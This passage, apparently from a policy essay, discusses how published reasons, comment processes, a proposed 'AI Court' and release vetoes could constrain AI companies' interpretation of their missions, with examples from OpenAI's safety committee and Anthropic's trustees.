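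Having to give reasons constrains people more when someone else can reject those reasons. US federal agencies must publish proposed rules, accept comments and respond to significant objections, and a court can strike down a rule if the agency doesn't explain it well enough. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) warns that organizations that can afford to keep taking part dominate this process, so an AI company that invited comments before each release might hear mostly from its rivals. Abiri's earlier proposal, *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), would have an "AI Court" build up case law about how AI models should behave. A similar court could review companies' published interpretations of their missions, but someone would have to choose its judges too.

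A company's existing checks determine whether published reasons or a new veto would constrain an interpreter more. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can already halt a release, and another veto would probably go to people who rely on the same staff for information. Publishing the committee's reasons, with security details removed, would be a stronger constraint, because the attorneys general could compare its decisions and question any that were inconsistent. Anthropic's trustees cannot halt a release, so a veto would add more there than published reasons, which could only help the trustees decide whether to replace the directors.
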